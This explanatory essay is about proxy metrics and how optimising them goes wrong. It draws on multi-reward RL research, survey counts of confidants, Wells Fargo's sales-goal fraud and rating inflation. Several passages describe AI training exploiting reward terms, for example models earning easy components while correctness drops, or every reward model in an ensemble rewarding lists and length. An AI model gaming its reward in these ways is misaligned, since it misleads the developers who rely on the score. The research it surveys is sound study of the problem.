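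The geometric mean rewards an equal split because the score is zero if any component is zero. The rates don't affect the best split. If she finds a way to collect contacts ten times as fast, she should still spend ten hours on them, although her score will more than double without any benefit to her friendships. A third formula scores people by their lowest component. She would then spend about 17 hours on ratings, 9 on meetings and 4 on contacts, since the slowest component to rise needs the most time. So how she spends her month depends on the formula, but none of the three gives her a reason to see her old friend.

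Most developers who combine rewards still add them together, which *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the dominant practical workaround when no single system can do best on every reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training AI agents, describes a reward that added correctness to four other terms, which covered things like citing evidence and avoiding redundant steps. These other terms were often easier to earn than correctness, so a model could collect them while its answers got worse.

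Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to adding the rewards together. Very different combinations of strengths can give the same total, so training drifts towards whichever component is easiest to raise or produces reward most often. Their method gives more weight during training to components that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. It gave more balanced results and better performance than fixed weights on reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other options, such as ranking the rewards by priority and using the lower ones only to break ties, or maximising one reward while requiring a minimum on the rest. These methods could also suit social rewards with several parts, such as the three-part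 reward that Sotopia-RL uses to train AI systems in social skills, but they can't account for qualities that nobody has chosen to measure.

### Effort that no component counts

Economists studied the old friend's problem long before machine learning researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy signals of some of them. Pay is α*x* + β, where *x* is measured performance, α is the bonus per unit and β is the fixed part. In the main version, how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task makes another hour on any other task more burdensome.

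Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. They also assume that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Under a fixed wage, the client gets some speed and some of the unmeasured qualities. With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder does best by putting all his effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

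The conclusion depends on how the tasks interact. Take a teacher who covers basic skills, which a test can measure, and creative thinking, which it cannot. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus for test results has the same sign as

*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on basic skills and on creative thinking. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one makes further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly creative teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus is smaller and can even be negative. If each makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one. The woman's forfeit for falling short of forty contacts works like a bonus on contacts. It does harm if the messages use up her evenings, but it could help if phoning people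 is how she arranges to see her old friend.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company can put some staff on commission and pay others a flat wage to look after existing customers, but the woman cannot hand her old friendship over to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits earlier research on electronics firms, which found that the firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. They explain the pattern by arguing that strong commissions would draw attention away from customers' goodwill, which is even harder to measure. The pattern could also have other causes.

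In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how severe this neglect can become when an AI system does the optimising. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. The system maximises a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. They prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could still raise an included attribute by taking resources from an omitted one. This is why the old friend gets no hours under either the sum or the geometric mean.

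Driving an attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous, but the paper's second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee the person's wellbeing ends up below any chosen level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

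Their example is a system that recommends content, which is close to the case of Facebook's weighted score for meaningful social interactions. The designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a limit of the same form as the one on the breadth and depth of the woman's social life. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, the total again rises and then falls. It eventually falls with every other pair too.

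The example also shows that a longer list of components can help, because it leaves less out. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system reaches a total of 10 if it maximises one attribute, 14.1 if it maximises two and 17.3 if it maximises three. But if an omitted attribute can keep falling, leaving out just one can cause unlimited harm. For the woman, the loss is probably limited, since the worst outcome is that the friendship ends.

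Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged and score the included ones as the person would, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The woman could set aside five hours for her friend and optimise only the other twenty-five. But a designer often doesn't know which attributes the proxy omits. The second remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the proxy.

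### Combined reward models and constrained training

A component included in the score can also go wrong if people optimise it too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first study of this problem in composite rewards, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component of the reward compared the model's wording with a person's reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. To evaluate the text, they averaged other measures of its quality and variety instead of using human judgement.

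When they trained on either component alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point the component's *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface showing the average for each combination of the two components, and it did not peak where both components were at their proxy points. The safe limit for one component therefore depends on the level of the other, so testing components one at a time is unreliable.

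Their constrained method sets a target for each component instead of maximizing it. In the version that did best, the model is trained to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each component to its proxy point. During training, a component's weight rises while the component is below its target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the component back down.

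This method beat the fixed weighted sum, even though both had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did using the separately measured proxy points. The woman could do the same by aiming for twenty contacts and four evenings a month and ignoring any surplus, but she would need to know where higher counts stop helping.

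Finding that out takes the most effort, because somebody has to measure the real goal at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusted the targets within a single run. It worked well, but they caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer. They tested only two components, one small model and a stand-in for human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, and sets the target to the most cautious proxy point from several runs.

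### Ensembles of reward models

A composite can also combine several attempts to measure the same thing. In AI training this is called an ensemble, and developers use it in the hope that different reward models will make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the "gold" reward model experiment by Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models in place of one. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random starting settings and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways:

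- The mean. One model that badly overrates an answer can still pull this up.
- The lowest of the five scores. This is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer.
- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement, calculated as a constant times the variance of the five scores.

People often disagree about which answer is better, so in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels. When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the final gold score was about 30% higher with ensembles than with the average single model when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then fell when the system used the mean, but not when it used either of the two cautious methods. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model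 needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members shared their initial training on general text with ensembles whose members had each gone through it separately. In one test on summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the original system 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when the first kind of ensemble did, and 90% when the second kind did. More varied members helped, as the averaging formula predicts.

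Some failures survived even in the more varied ensembles. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% were. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them short and removed numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble had rated these habits highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from anything in the preference data, to a region where all the reward models make the same error. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, so training can still exploit it.

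Later theory supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, training on it approaches the result of training on the true reward. If the models share a bias, training instead approaches the result that bias favors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement among judges can reveal one judge's mistakes but not a mistake they all make, so penalizing disagreement doesn't protect against shared mistakes.

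The club's trust ratings have the same weakness. If a newcomer has charmed everyone who rates him, his ratings will be high and similar. Asking ten more members over drinks probably won't change that. The woman would learn more from one person who has lent him money.

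## Counting friends, confidants and customer accounts

The woman in the opening example counts her contacts because she cannot easily count the people she is close to. Sociologists have tried to count close relationships directly by asking people in surveys to name theirs. Nobody gains from a high count in these surveys, but the counts can still change a lot for reasons unrelated to friendship.

### Naming confidants

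The best-known count comes from the General Social Survey, which interviews a sample of American adults, mostly in person. In 1985 interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" in the last six months. First names or initials were enough. If someone stopped before five names, the interviewer asked whether there was anyone else. The interviewer then asked a set of questions about each person on the list.

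Interviewers asked the same question in 2004. *Social isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported that the average number of names had fallen by about a third, from 2.94 to 2.08. The share who named nobody had risen from about 10% to about 25%, and newspapers reported that Americans were getting lonelier. The organisation that ran the survey later discovered that it had recorded 41 missing answers as "no names", and the corrected shares were 8% and 23%.

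Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009) that the collapse had probably never happened, because other survey answers contradicted it. In 2002, when interviewers asked people how many friends and relatives they felt close enough to discuss personal problems with, not counting workmates or anyone at home, only about 5% had nobody. In 2004, 80% of those who named no confidant also said they kept in contact with at least three friends or relatives outside home and work.

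The people who named nobody also included some who were unlikely to lack a confidant. Fischer looked at married people with postgraduate degrees whom the interviewer had rated as friendly. In the 1980s surveys, all 102 such people named at least one person. In 2004, 18% of the 88 such people named nobody, not even their spouse.

One possible cause was the order of the questions. The 2004 question came near the end of a long interview, straight after a section on clubs and organisations. Anyone who mentioned a membership could be asked for the organisation's address and a leader's telephone number, so people may have learned that naming things led to more questions. But among people who belonged to no organisation, and so were never asked for those details, the share naming nobody still rose from 8% in 1987 to 34%. Fischer therefore suspected a technical error as well. Moving a random 20%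 of the 1985 respondents to "no names" gave 27% naming nobody, close to the 25% in the unweighted 2004 data.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, accepted half of this. They fitted a model in which people gain and lose confidants at steady rates. It predicts how many people have no confidants from how many have one, two, three and so on. About 208 more people named no confidants in the 2004 data than the model predicted, and 42 more in the 1985 data. Without the excess, the share with no confidants rose only from 6% to 10%.

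McPherson and colleagues still found a drop of about one confidant on average, and they pointed out that wrongly recording some people as naming nobody could not have shortened everyone else's list. Those other lists did get shorter, and Fischer's own table implies that the average among people who named anyone fell from about 3.3 names to 2.7. McPherson and colleagues put the odds of sampling error producing the overall drop at less than one in a trillion. That rules out chance, but a tiring questionnaire or a hurried interviewer would also shorten people's lists.

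### Who does the asking

Interviewers have a motive to record few names, since each name brings more questions. In *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator*, Marsden (2001) examined interviewers' influence on such counts three years before the disputed 2004 survey. Lewis (2013) reports in *Buddy system* that the sociologists Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin later concluded that the survey's result was an artefact. Some interviewers had reported improbably high numbers of people with no confidants.

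A German survey shows the likely mechanism more clearly, because its designers changed the interviewers' workload partway through. *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question* (Josten and Trappmann, 2016) compares two groups of interviewers. One group visited people at home, with little supervision, and earned a fixed amount for each completed interview. The other interviewed by telephone for an hourly wage while supervisors listened in. Both groups asked people how many close friends and relatives they had outside the household. In the third year, the designers added five questions about each of the three closest, so an interviewer who recorded nobody could skip fifteen questions.

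The share of people with fewer than three close contacts rose from 28.7% to 40.2% in home interviews, but only from 13.6% to 14.1% in telephone interviews. Isolated people may be harder to reach by telephone, which could explain why the home figure was higher to begin with, but not why it rose so much. Among 2,996 people whom the same interviewer visited in both years, the average count, capped at three, fell from 2.46 to 2.19. The way the survey company paid its interviewers seems to have lowered the count, even though nobody had set a target for the number of friends.

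The wording is also a problem. Lee and Bearman, in *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017), argue that people interviewed during the heated 2004 election season took "important matters" to mean political matters and so gave fewer names. They conclude that the survey gives no grounds for saying that Americans had become more isolated. In a later American survey, described in *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America*, researchers asked people who named nobody whether they had no one to talk to or nothing important to talk about.

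A similar puzzle has since appeared in Taiwan. In 1997 and 2017, interviewers there asked people whom they talked to most about personal matters, worries or private concerns. The share who named nobody rose from 6% to 32%. A 2026 analysis, *Social Isolation by Design*, estimates a rise from 4.6% to 22% for people with average characteristics such as age and education. It also reports that in 2017, people who denied being jealous, gossiping or wanting to take advantage of others named fewer confidants and were more likely to name none. Since almost everyone does these things at times, the denials suggest that these people wanted to look virtuous to the interviewer.

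The share of Taiwanese respondents who denied all three rose from 27% in 2006 to 48% in 2017. People may therefore have become more reluctant to discuss their private lives with a stranger, without having fewer people to confide in. The 1997 interviewers did not ask about jealousy or gossip, so nobody can tell how much of the rise this reluctance explains. Some of the seemingly virtuous people may also have in fact had fewer confidants.

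Americans may have had somewhat fewer confidants in 2004 than in 1985, but a near-tripling of isolation does not look credible. The number of names people give depends on how many confidants they have, but also on their patience, how they read the question and how diligent the interviewer is. If those other influences stay roughly constant, the count can still show which groups have more confidants, but it is unreliable for comparing two years if they changed in between.

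The 2004 data can also be used to check the woman's proxy. McPherson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.17 between the number of confidants people named and the number of friends and relatives they kept in contact with. The contact count was measured on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge numbers would not dominate. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.03, so contacts account for only about 3% of the variation in confidants. Errors in both counts lower the correlation, so the true link is probably stronger. Still, her weekly count was likely a weak guide to her closest relationships even before she sent any birthday messages.

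### One-sided friendships

A list of friends also gives only one person's view. Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016), in *Are You Your Friends' Friend?*, asked 84 students on a management course to score every other student from 0, for a stranger, to 5, for a best friend. The students also predicted the score each of the others would give them. A score of 3 or more counted as naming a friend. In 94% of such cases (1,273 of 1,353), the student expected the other person to name them back, but only 53% of the friendships (413 of 775) were mutual. In five other groups, the mutual share ranged from 34% to 53%.

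The 94% and the 53% are not directly comparable. If the 775 friendships were individual nominations, the number of mutual ones would be even, but it is 413. The 775 therefore appear to be pairs of students in which at least one named the other. On that reading, about 70% of nominations were mutual, because each mutual pair contains two nominations and each one-sided pair contains one. The students were still much too confident, though by less than the gap between the two published percentages.

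The students used the word "friend" generously, naming about sixteen classmates each. In an earlier study, adolescents could name at most ten best friends at school, and 64% of their nominations were mutual. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that many one-sided nominations are aspirational, meaning that people name someone of higher status who has more friends to choose from.

A friendship's influence on behavior may depend on whether it is mutual. In a fitness experiment, researchers assigned each of 76 people two "buddies" whose progress they could follow. People increased their activity more when they and their buddies considered each other friends, and also when only the buddy considered them a friend. There was no clear effect when only they considered the buddy a friend. With so few people, the differences between these kinds of friendship could be due to chance.

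Someone could double their list of friends by using the word more loosely, without changing anyone else's opinion of them. A follower count is also one-sided, but it depends on other people's choices. A score for interactions between friends at least records something that passes between two people. Asking both people whether they are friends is a better check, but it is awkward to do outside a survey.

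### Products per household

Businesses also count their relationships. From at least 2000 until 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo published the average number of products, such as current accounts, savings accounts, debit cards, credit cards and online bill payment, held by each household that used its branches. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank has admitted is true, executives presented the growth of this number to investors as proof that their strategy was working. The bank claimed that it started from customers' needs and treated each product as part of "a full and long-lasting relationship".

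The number of products a household held was a sensible proxy at first. Someone who is happy with a bank may well bring it their savings and their mortgage, so a household with six products probably did have a closer tie to the bank than a household with one. But the bank then told its staff to raise the number of products per household.

Carrie Tolstedt, the head of Wells Fargo's branches, warned in a 2004 email that rewarding staff for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". The bank's independent directors quote the email in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). She declined to be interviewed for their inquiry, so the report's account of her reasons comes from other people and from documents.

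Under Tolstedt, sales goals rose almost every year until 2013. Insiders called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Regular reports ranked regions and districts, and employees could check their scorecards against the plan at any time. Every January, managers set higher daily targets. Some staff held back accounts that customers had requested in December so the sales would count in the new year.

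Bonuses added to the pressure to sell. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made thirteen could earn $800. But employees who broke the rules seldom mentioned bonuses and more often blamed pressure from managers. Many believed they could lose their jobs for missing the goals. Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, which included accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open still more of them to show growth.

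Employees called the results "gaming", and it took many forms:

- They opened accounts and cards without the customer's consent, sometimes forging a signature.
- They created a PIN for an unauthorised debit card, which let them enrol the customer in online banking and claim credit for that too.
- They told customers that a product came only in a package with others, a practice that the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, lists in its charges as "bundling".
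- They persuaded customers to make a token payment through a bill-payment service, because the service counted as a sale only after a payment.
- They opened needless accounts for relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts and her husband had 21.

Between 2011 and early 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for this kind of misconduct. When John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in 2013 that about 1% of branch-banking staff were losing their jobs for it each year, he took this as evidence that the other 99% were behaving properly. The bank's directors point out that the 1% included only those who were caught.

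### Funded accounts and evaded surveys

The problem also showed up in the bank's funding rate, the share of new current and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. The bank began tracking this rate in 2002 because customers who want a new account usually put money in it. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to meet. It began to recover in 2013, when the bank eased the goals slightly and started to tighten its controls, and it passed 95% by 2016. In every year from 2008, the January rate was below the average for the year. Slow changes in the economy or in what customers wanted could not easily explain a dip that came back with each January sales campaign.

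At first, the funding rate was a held-out measure, but the bank then attached rewards to it. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if their district's rate fell below 85%. By the end of 2013, the rate also affected ordinary bankers' pay. Deposits already affected individual sales counts, since at one point a new account had to hold $100 before it counted for the employee.

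Some employees responded with "simulated funding", moving a customer's money from an existing account into the new one or briefly depositing their own. Consultants later found that staff might have opened about 1.5 million accounts without permission between May 2011 and July 2015 and funded them this way. Managers also learned from the minimum standard how much poor quality the bank would tolerate. The head of the Arizona branches told one manager to keep the funding rate above 87.5% and warned of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

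Faked deposits raise the funding rate, so they could explain some of the recovery after 2013. The number of suspect accounts peaked in early 2012, almost reached that level again in the third quarter of 2013, and then fell steadily until the data end in July 2015. The funding rate kept rising while suspected faking declined, which suggests that most of the recovery was real.

Customer satisfaction also counted towards bonuses, alongside sales and profit, so the bank was in effect rewarding staff for a composite score. Some staff gamed the satisfaction component too, by entering false telephone numbers or replacing a customer's email address with their own, so that the bank could not survey customers who might give less than a perfect rating. One branch manager falsified numbers and told her employees to do the same, which led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers.

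In 2015 Stumpf wrote that about two thirds of the people dismissed for gaming had manipulated the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. According to the Justice Department, millions of customers' accounts listed a Wells Fargo email address, a generic false telephone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. Staff sometimes altered these details to avoid surveys and sometimes to stop customers learning about unauthorised accounts. The department's statement gives no separate figures for the two motives.

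Suppose that 20 of a branch's 100 customers have accounts they never asked for, and staff alter the contact details of 15 of those 20. A survey can now reach 85 customers, of whom only 5, or 6%, have a complaint, although the true share is 20%. Surveying the branch more often would not help, because the 15 customers would still be unreachable. A survey of patients had cast doubt on the English hospitals' official waiting times, but at Wells Fargo the employees being checked had some control over who could answer the survey. Wells Fargo's directors list good customer survey results among the reasons Stumpf was slow to question the sales model.

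### How far the published number was wrong

The fraud had little effect on the published count. A consulting firm working for the directors' inquiry recalculated products per household without the unfunded accounts that earlier consultants had identified. The figure fell by at most 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14 at the end of 2013. When the firm also removed accounts with suspected simulated funding and credit cards that customers might not have authorised, the largest fall was 0.04, less than 1%. The calculation leaves out unauthorised debit cards and bill-payment services, so it understates the effect of fraud by an unknown amount.

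Unused products distorted the count more. According to the Justice Department, senior managers recognised in 2015 that customers had not used as many as 10% of the counted accounts in the previous twelve months, or about 0.6 products per household. The bank usually closed an unfunded account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay in the count for up to four years.

The bank reported a record for 2013, when the count rose by 0.11. Of this, 0.04 came from adding an existing service for sending money abroad to the list of products, and 0.07 came from an increase in products that had been inactive for at least a year. Managers later developed a measure of "active" products but never published it, partly because investors might have asked about past sales practices.

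Some of these unused products resulted from sales pressure, as when a banker persuaded a customer to accept a second current account she would never use. Others would have existed without sales goals, because people take out cards and forget about them. The statement does not break the 10% down into these two kinds. Counting only active products would have excluded both, but the count would still have been a rough guide to relationships, since a customer with one account may recommend the bank to all her friends.

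The fraud mainly damaged the bank's relationships with its customers. Customers paid fees they did not owe, some had their credit ratings harmed, and employees misused their personal information. The average number of accounts per household could not show this, because a forged account raised it as much as a wanted one. After the bank's settlements with regulators revealed the scale of the misconduct in September 2016, three sharp falls in its share price reduced its market value by about $7.8 billion.

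Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals the following month. Its new pay plan had a larger fixed part and based bonuses on customer service, keeping customers and building long-term relationships. This put new pressure on measures of customers' experience, which staff had already found ways to distort. The bank also began sending customers an automatic email to confirm each new account, which works only if the address on file is correct. It hired an outside company to send in mystery shoppers as well.

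## Measuring and rating trust

Many customers went on trusting Wells Fargo while its staff opened accounts in their names without their permission. Even an accurate survey of that trust would have been a poor guide to how the bank was treating them.

A "trust score" may measure how much a person trusts others, how much others trust them, or how trustworthy they are. The club's ratings show how much others trust a member, but the woman who is looking for friends cares more about trustworthiness, because she wants to know who would keep a secret or repay a loan.

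### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues against trying to raise trust in general. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says. Her example of too much trust is the people who handed their savings to Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose investment business was a fraud. O'Neill would aim for more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy, so people first have to judge who is trustworthy. She is also wary of numerical targets, and remarks in the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O’Neill* that metrics in fields such as higher education "sound wonderful but create perverse incentives".

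Suppose a town has 100 builders, 80 honest and 20 dishonest, and a customer trusts 60 of the honest ones and 5 of the dishonest ones. She therefore trusts 65% of the builders. A public register of past work might help her recognise 15 more honest builders, raising the figure to 80%. An advertising campaign might instead persuade her to trust the other 15 dishonest builders, also raising the figure to 80%. She judges 75 of the 100 builders correctly at first, but would judge 90 correctly with the register and only 60 after the advertising.

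Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, explains that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. A firm that wants more trust can behave better, make its good behaviour easier to check, or merely look trustworthy. If its target is the level of trust, all three count equally, and looking trustworthy may well be the cheapest. Misplaced trust has no value for the person who places it, but the lecture notes that it can be quite valuable to "those in the business of duping others". Users' approval is a similarly imperfect measure of an AI system's answers, since people can approve of a wrong answer.

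### The trust game

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, tested whether a standard survey question about trust predicts what people do with real money. The question comes from the General Social Survey, which also asked Americans about their confidants. It asks whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Harvard students answered this and many other questions, and three to four weeks later they played a trust game in pairs:

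1. The sender receives $15.
2. The sender passes on any part of it. Suppose this is $4, which leaves $11.
3. The experimenters double the amount sent, so the recipient gets $8.
4. The recipient returns any part of that. If the recipient returns $1, the sender ends with $12 and the recipient with $7.

This sender would have done better to keep the $15. But if she had sent all of it and the recipient had returned $18 of the resulting $30, she would have ended with $18 and the recipient with $12. A sender gains only if the recipient returns more than she sent, and the rules don't require the recipient to return anything. Glaeser and colleagues treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Other researchers have used similar games to study whether controlling people makes them less cooperative.

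The 96 senders sent $12.41 on average and got back $12.30. Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the rest, a difference well within chance. But recipients who had given that answer returned a share about 11 percentage points larger than other recipients. The question therefore predicted trustworthiness better than trust. The result for senders is imprecise, though, because 71% of them sent the full $15 and the game could not measure differences in trust within that group. The data are compatible with a true difference of about $2 in either direction.

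More specific questions better predicted how much money students sent. Students who disagreed that strangers can no longer be trusted sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Students who more often lent money or belongings, or left their door unlocked, also tended to send more.

Students' descriptions of their own trustworthiness did not predict how much they returned. Half the recipients were also given the chance to promise that they would return at least as much as the sender had sent. All but one promised, but on average this half returned no larger a share than the other half. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether he trusts others. This may work in a survey, but if a lender used the question to screen applicants, they would soon learn to say that they trust others.

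Recipients' trustworthiness also depended on the sender. Twelve recipients returned nothing, and eleven of them had a sender of a different race, although such pairs made up only 59% of the total. The share returned was about 11 percentage points higher for senders who reported ten more close friends. A single trustworthiness score would average over differences in how a person treats different partners.

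### What the survey question measures

A 2003 study by Fehr and colleagues reached the opposite result. *Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra and Zingales, 2007) reports that in the study's large sample of German households, similar survey questions predicted how much people sent but not how much they returned.

Sapienza and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting trust into beliefs and preferences. How much someone sends depends on what she expects the recipient to return, how much she dislikes risk, and how much she cares about the recipient's income. She might keep her money out of caution even if she expects a fair return, or send it out of generosity even if she expects little back.

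To separate the two, they ran a larger game with MBA students at the University of Chicago, 502 of whom agreed to the use of their data. Senders had $50, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent, so a sender lost money if less than a third of the tripled amount came back. Every student played both roles, with different partners, and also predicted what a recipient would return for each possible amount. An accurate prediction could earn $10, which gave students a reason to state what they actually expected. They were somewhat too optimistic, expecting about 32% of the tripled money back when recipients returned about 27%.

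Answers to the standard survey question correlated with these expectations, especially for large sums. Students also tended to expect others to behave as they themselves did, so in a group of similar people, such as Harvard undergraduates, someone who expects others to be trustworthy is likely to be trustworthy too. People in a national sample differ more, so their own conduct predicts a stranger's less well, and the link can disappear. This would explain both earlier results, but the experiment included only MBA students, so extending the explanation to German households is an inference.

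Whether survey answers correlate with trusting behaviour also depends on the rules of the game. In *Measuring trust*, Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) repeated the Harvard procedure and reproduced its results. They then used the original version of the game, in which the recipient also starts with some money, and found a significant correlation. One possible reason is that when the recipient starts with nothing, some senders pass on money out of fairness, which obscures how much they trust. The original game also tripled the money sent, whereas the Harvard version doubled it, so the recipient's starting money may not be the whole explanation.

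Aksoy and colleagues conclude that the survey and the game measure the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with the split between beliefs and preferences. But both studies suggest that the survey question is informative about how much people trust others. It is a less reliable measure of how trustworthy they are themselves.

### Rising ratings in online markets

Nobody in these experiments gained by giving a trusting answer to the survey, but freelancers who find work online do gain from good ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online market where employers hire people for tasks such as programming and then rate them from one to five stars. The rating is a composite score, with weights of 20% each for skills and quality of work, and 15% each for availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation.

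The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings went from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other online markets. Better work by freelancers might explain the rise, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other measures of employers' satisfaction that were under less pressure.

The first was a private rating that the platform did not show to freelancers or other employers. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, the average private rating fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly. In response to an earlier private question, about 15% of employers said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

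The second measure was the written comments. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early comments to predict their star ratings, then applied it to later ones. The average public rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over this period, but the model predicted a rise to only 4.25. On this estimate, about 68% of the rise was inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars for the same level of satisfaction. Training the model on comments from later years gave 57%. Comments may have become more generous too, in which case both figures are too low. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

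In March 2015 the platform began showing each freelancer's average private rating to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually could not tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the comments hardly changed. Since employers had little reason to fear retaliation, Filippas and colleagues attribute much of the inflation to employers' reluctance to harm a freelancer's prospects.

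In their model, this kindness makes a good rating less informative for the next employer. Suppose half of all freelancers are skilled and do good work 80% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. If every employer rates honestly, someone with a good rating for their last job has an 80% chance of being skilled. If only half of employers are willing to report bad work, the chance is 60%. If only a tenth are willing, it is 52%, hardly better than choosing at random. Someone with a bad rating still has only a 20% chance of being skilled, but few people receive one when so few employers will report bad work.

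In the real market, ratings became less informative but not useless. Filippas and colleagues estimate that differences between freelancers accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings in 2007 and 30% in 2016. They assume that freelancers' quality varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. The estimate also uses a separate average for each freelancer in each quarter. When an average covers only two or three ratings, it includes some of their noise, which is then counted as a difference between freelancers. Part of the decline could therefore reflect freelancers doing more jobs per quarter.

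Buyers can still learn from biased ratings if they see enough of them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to survey answers and data from eBay, and found that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type was above 95%. But buyers have to know how to read the scale. Filippas and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, and a seller with 98.2% was at the tenth percentile.

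### Bought stars and reviews

Ratings can rise in this way without any fraud, but some sellers also fake them. Faking ratings is hard in the freelance market, because only an employer who has paid for a job can rate it, and more expensive jobs count for more. Open review sites are easier to manipulate. Filippas and colleagues describe earlier research that found restaurants used fake Yelp reviews to improve their own reputation and to damage competitors.

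On GitHub, the main website for sharing computer code, anyone with an account can give a project a star, even if they have never used it. Developers often look at stars when they choose whose code to run. This choice is partly about trust, because the code may steal their data.

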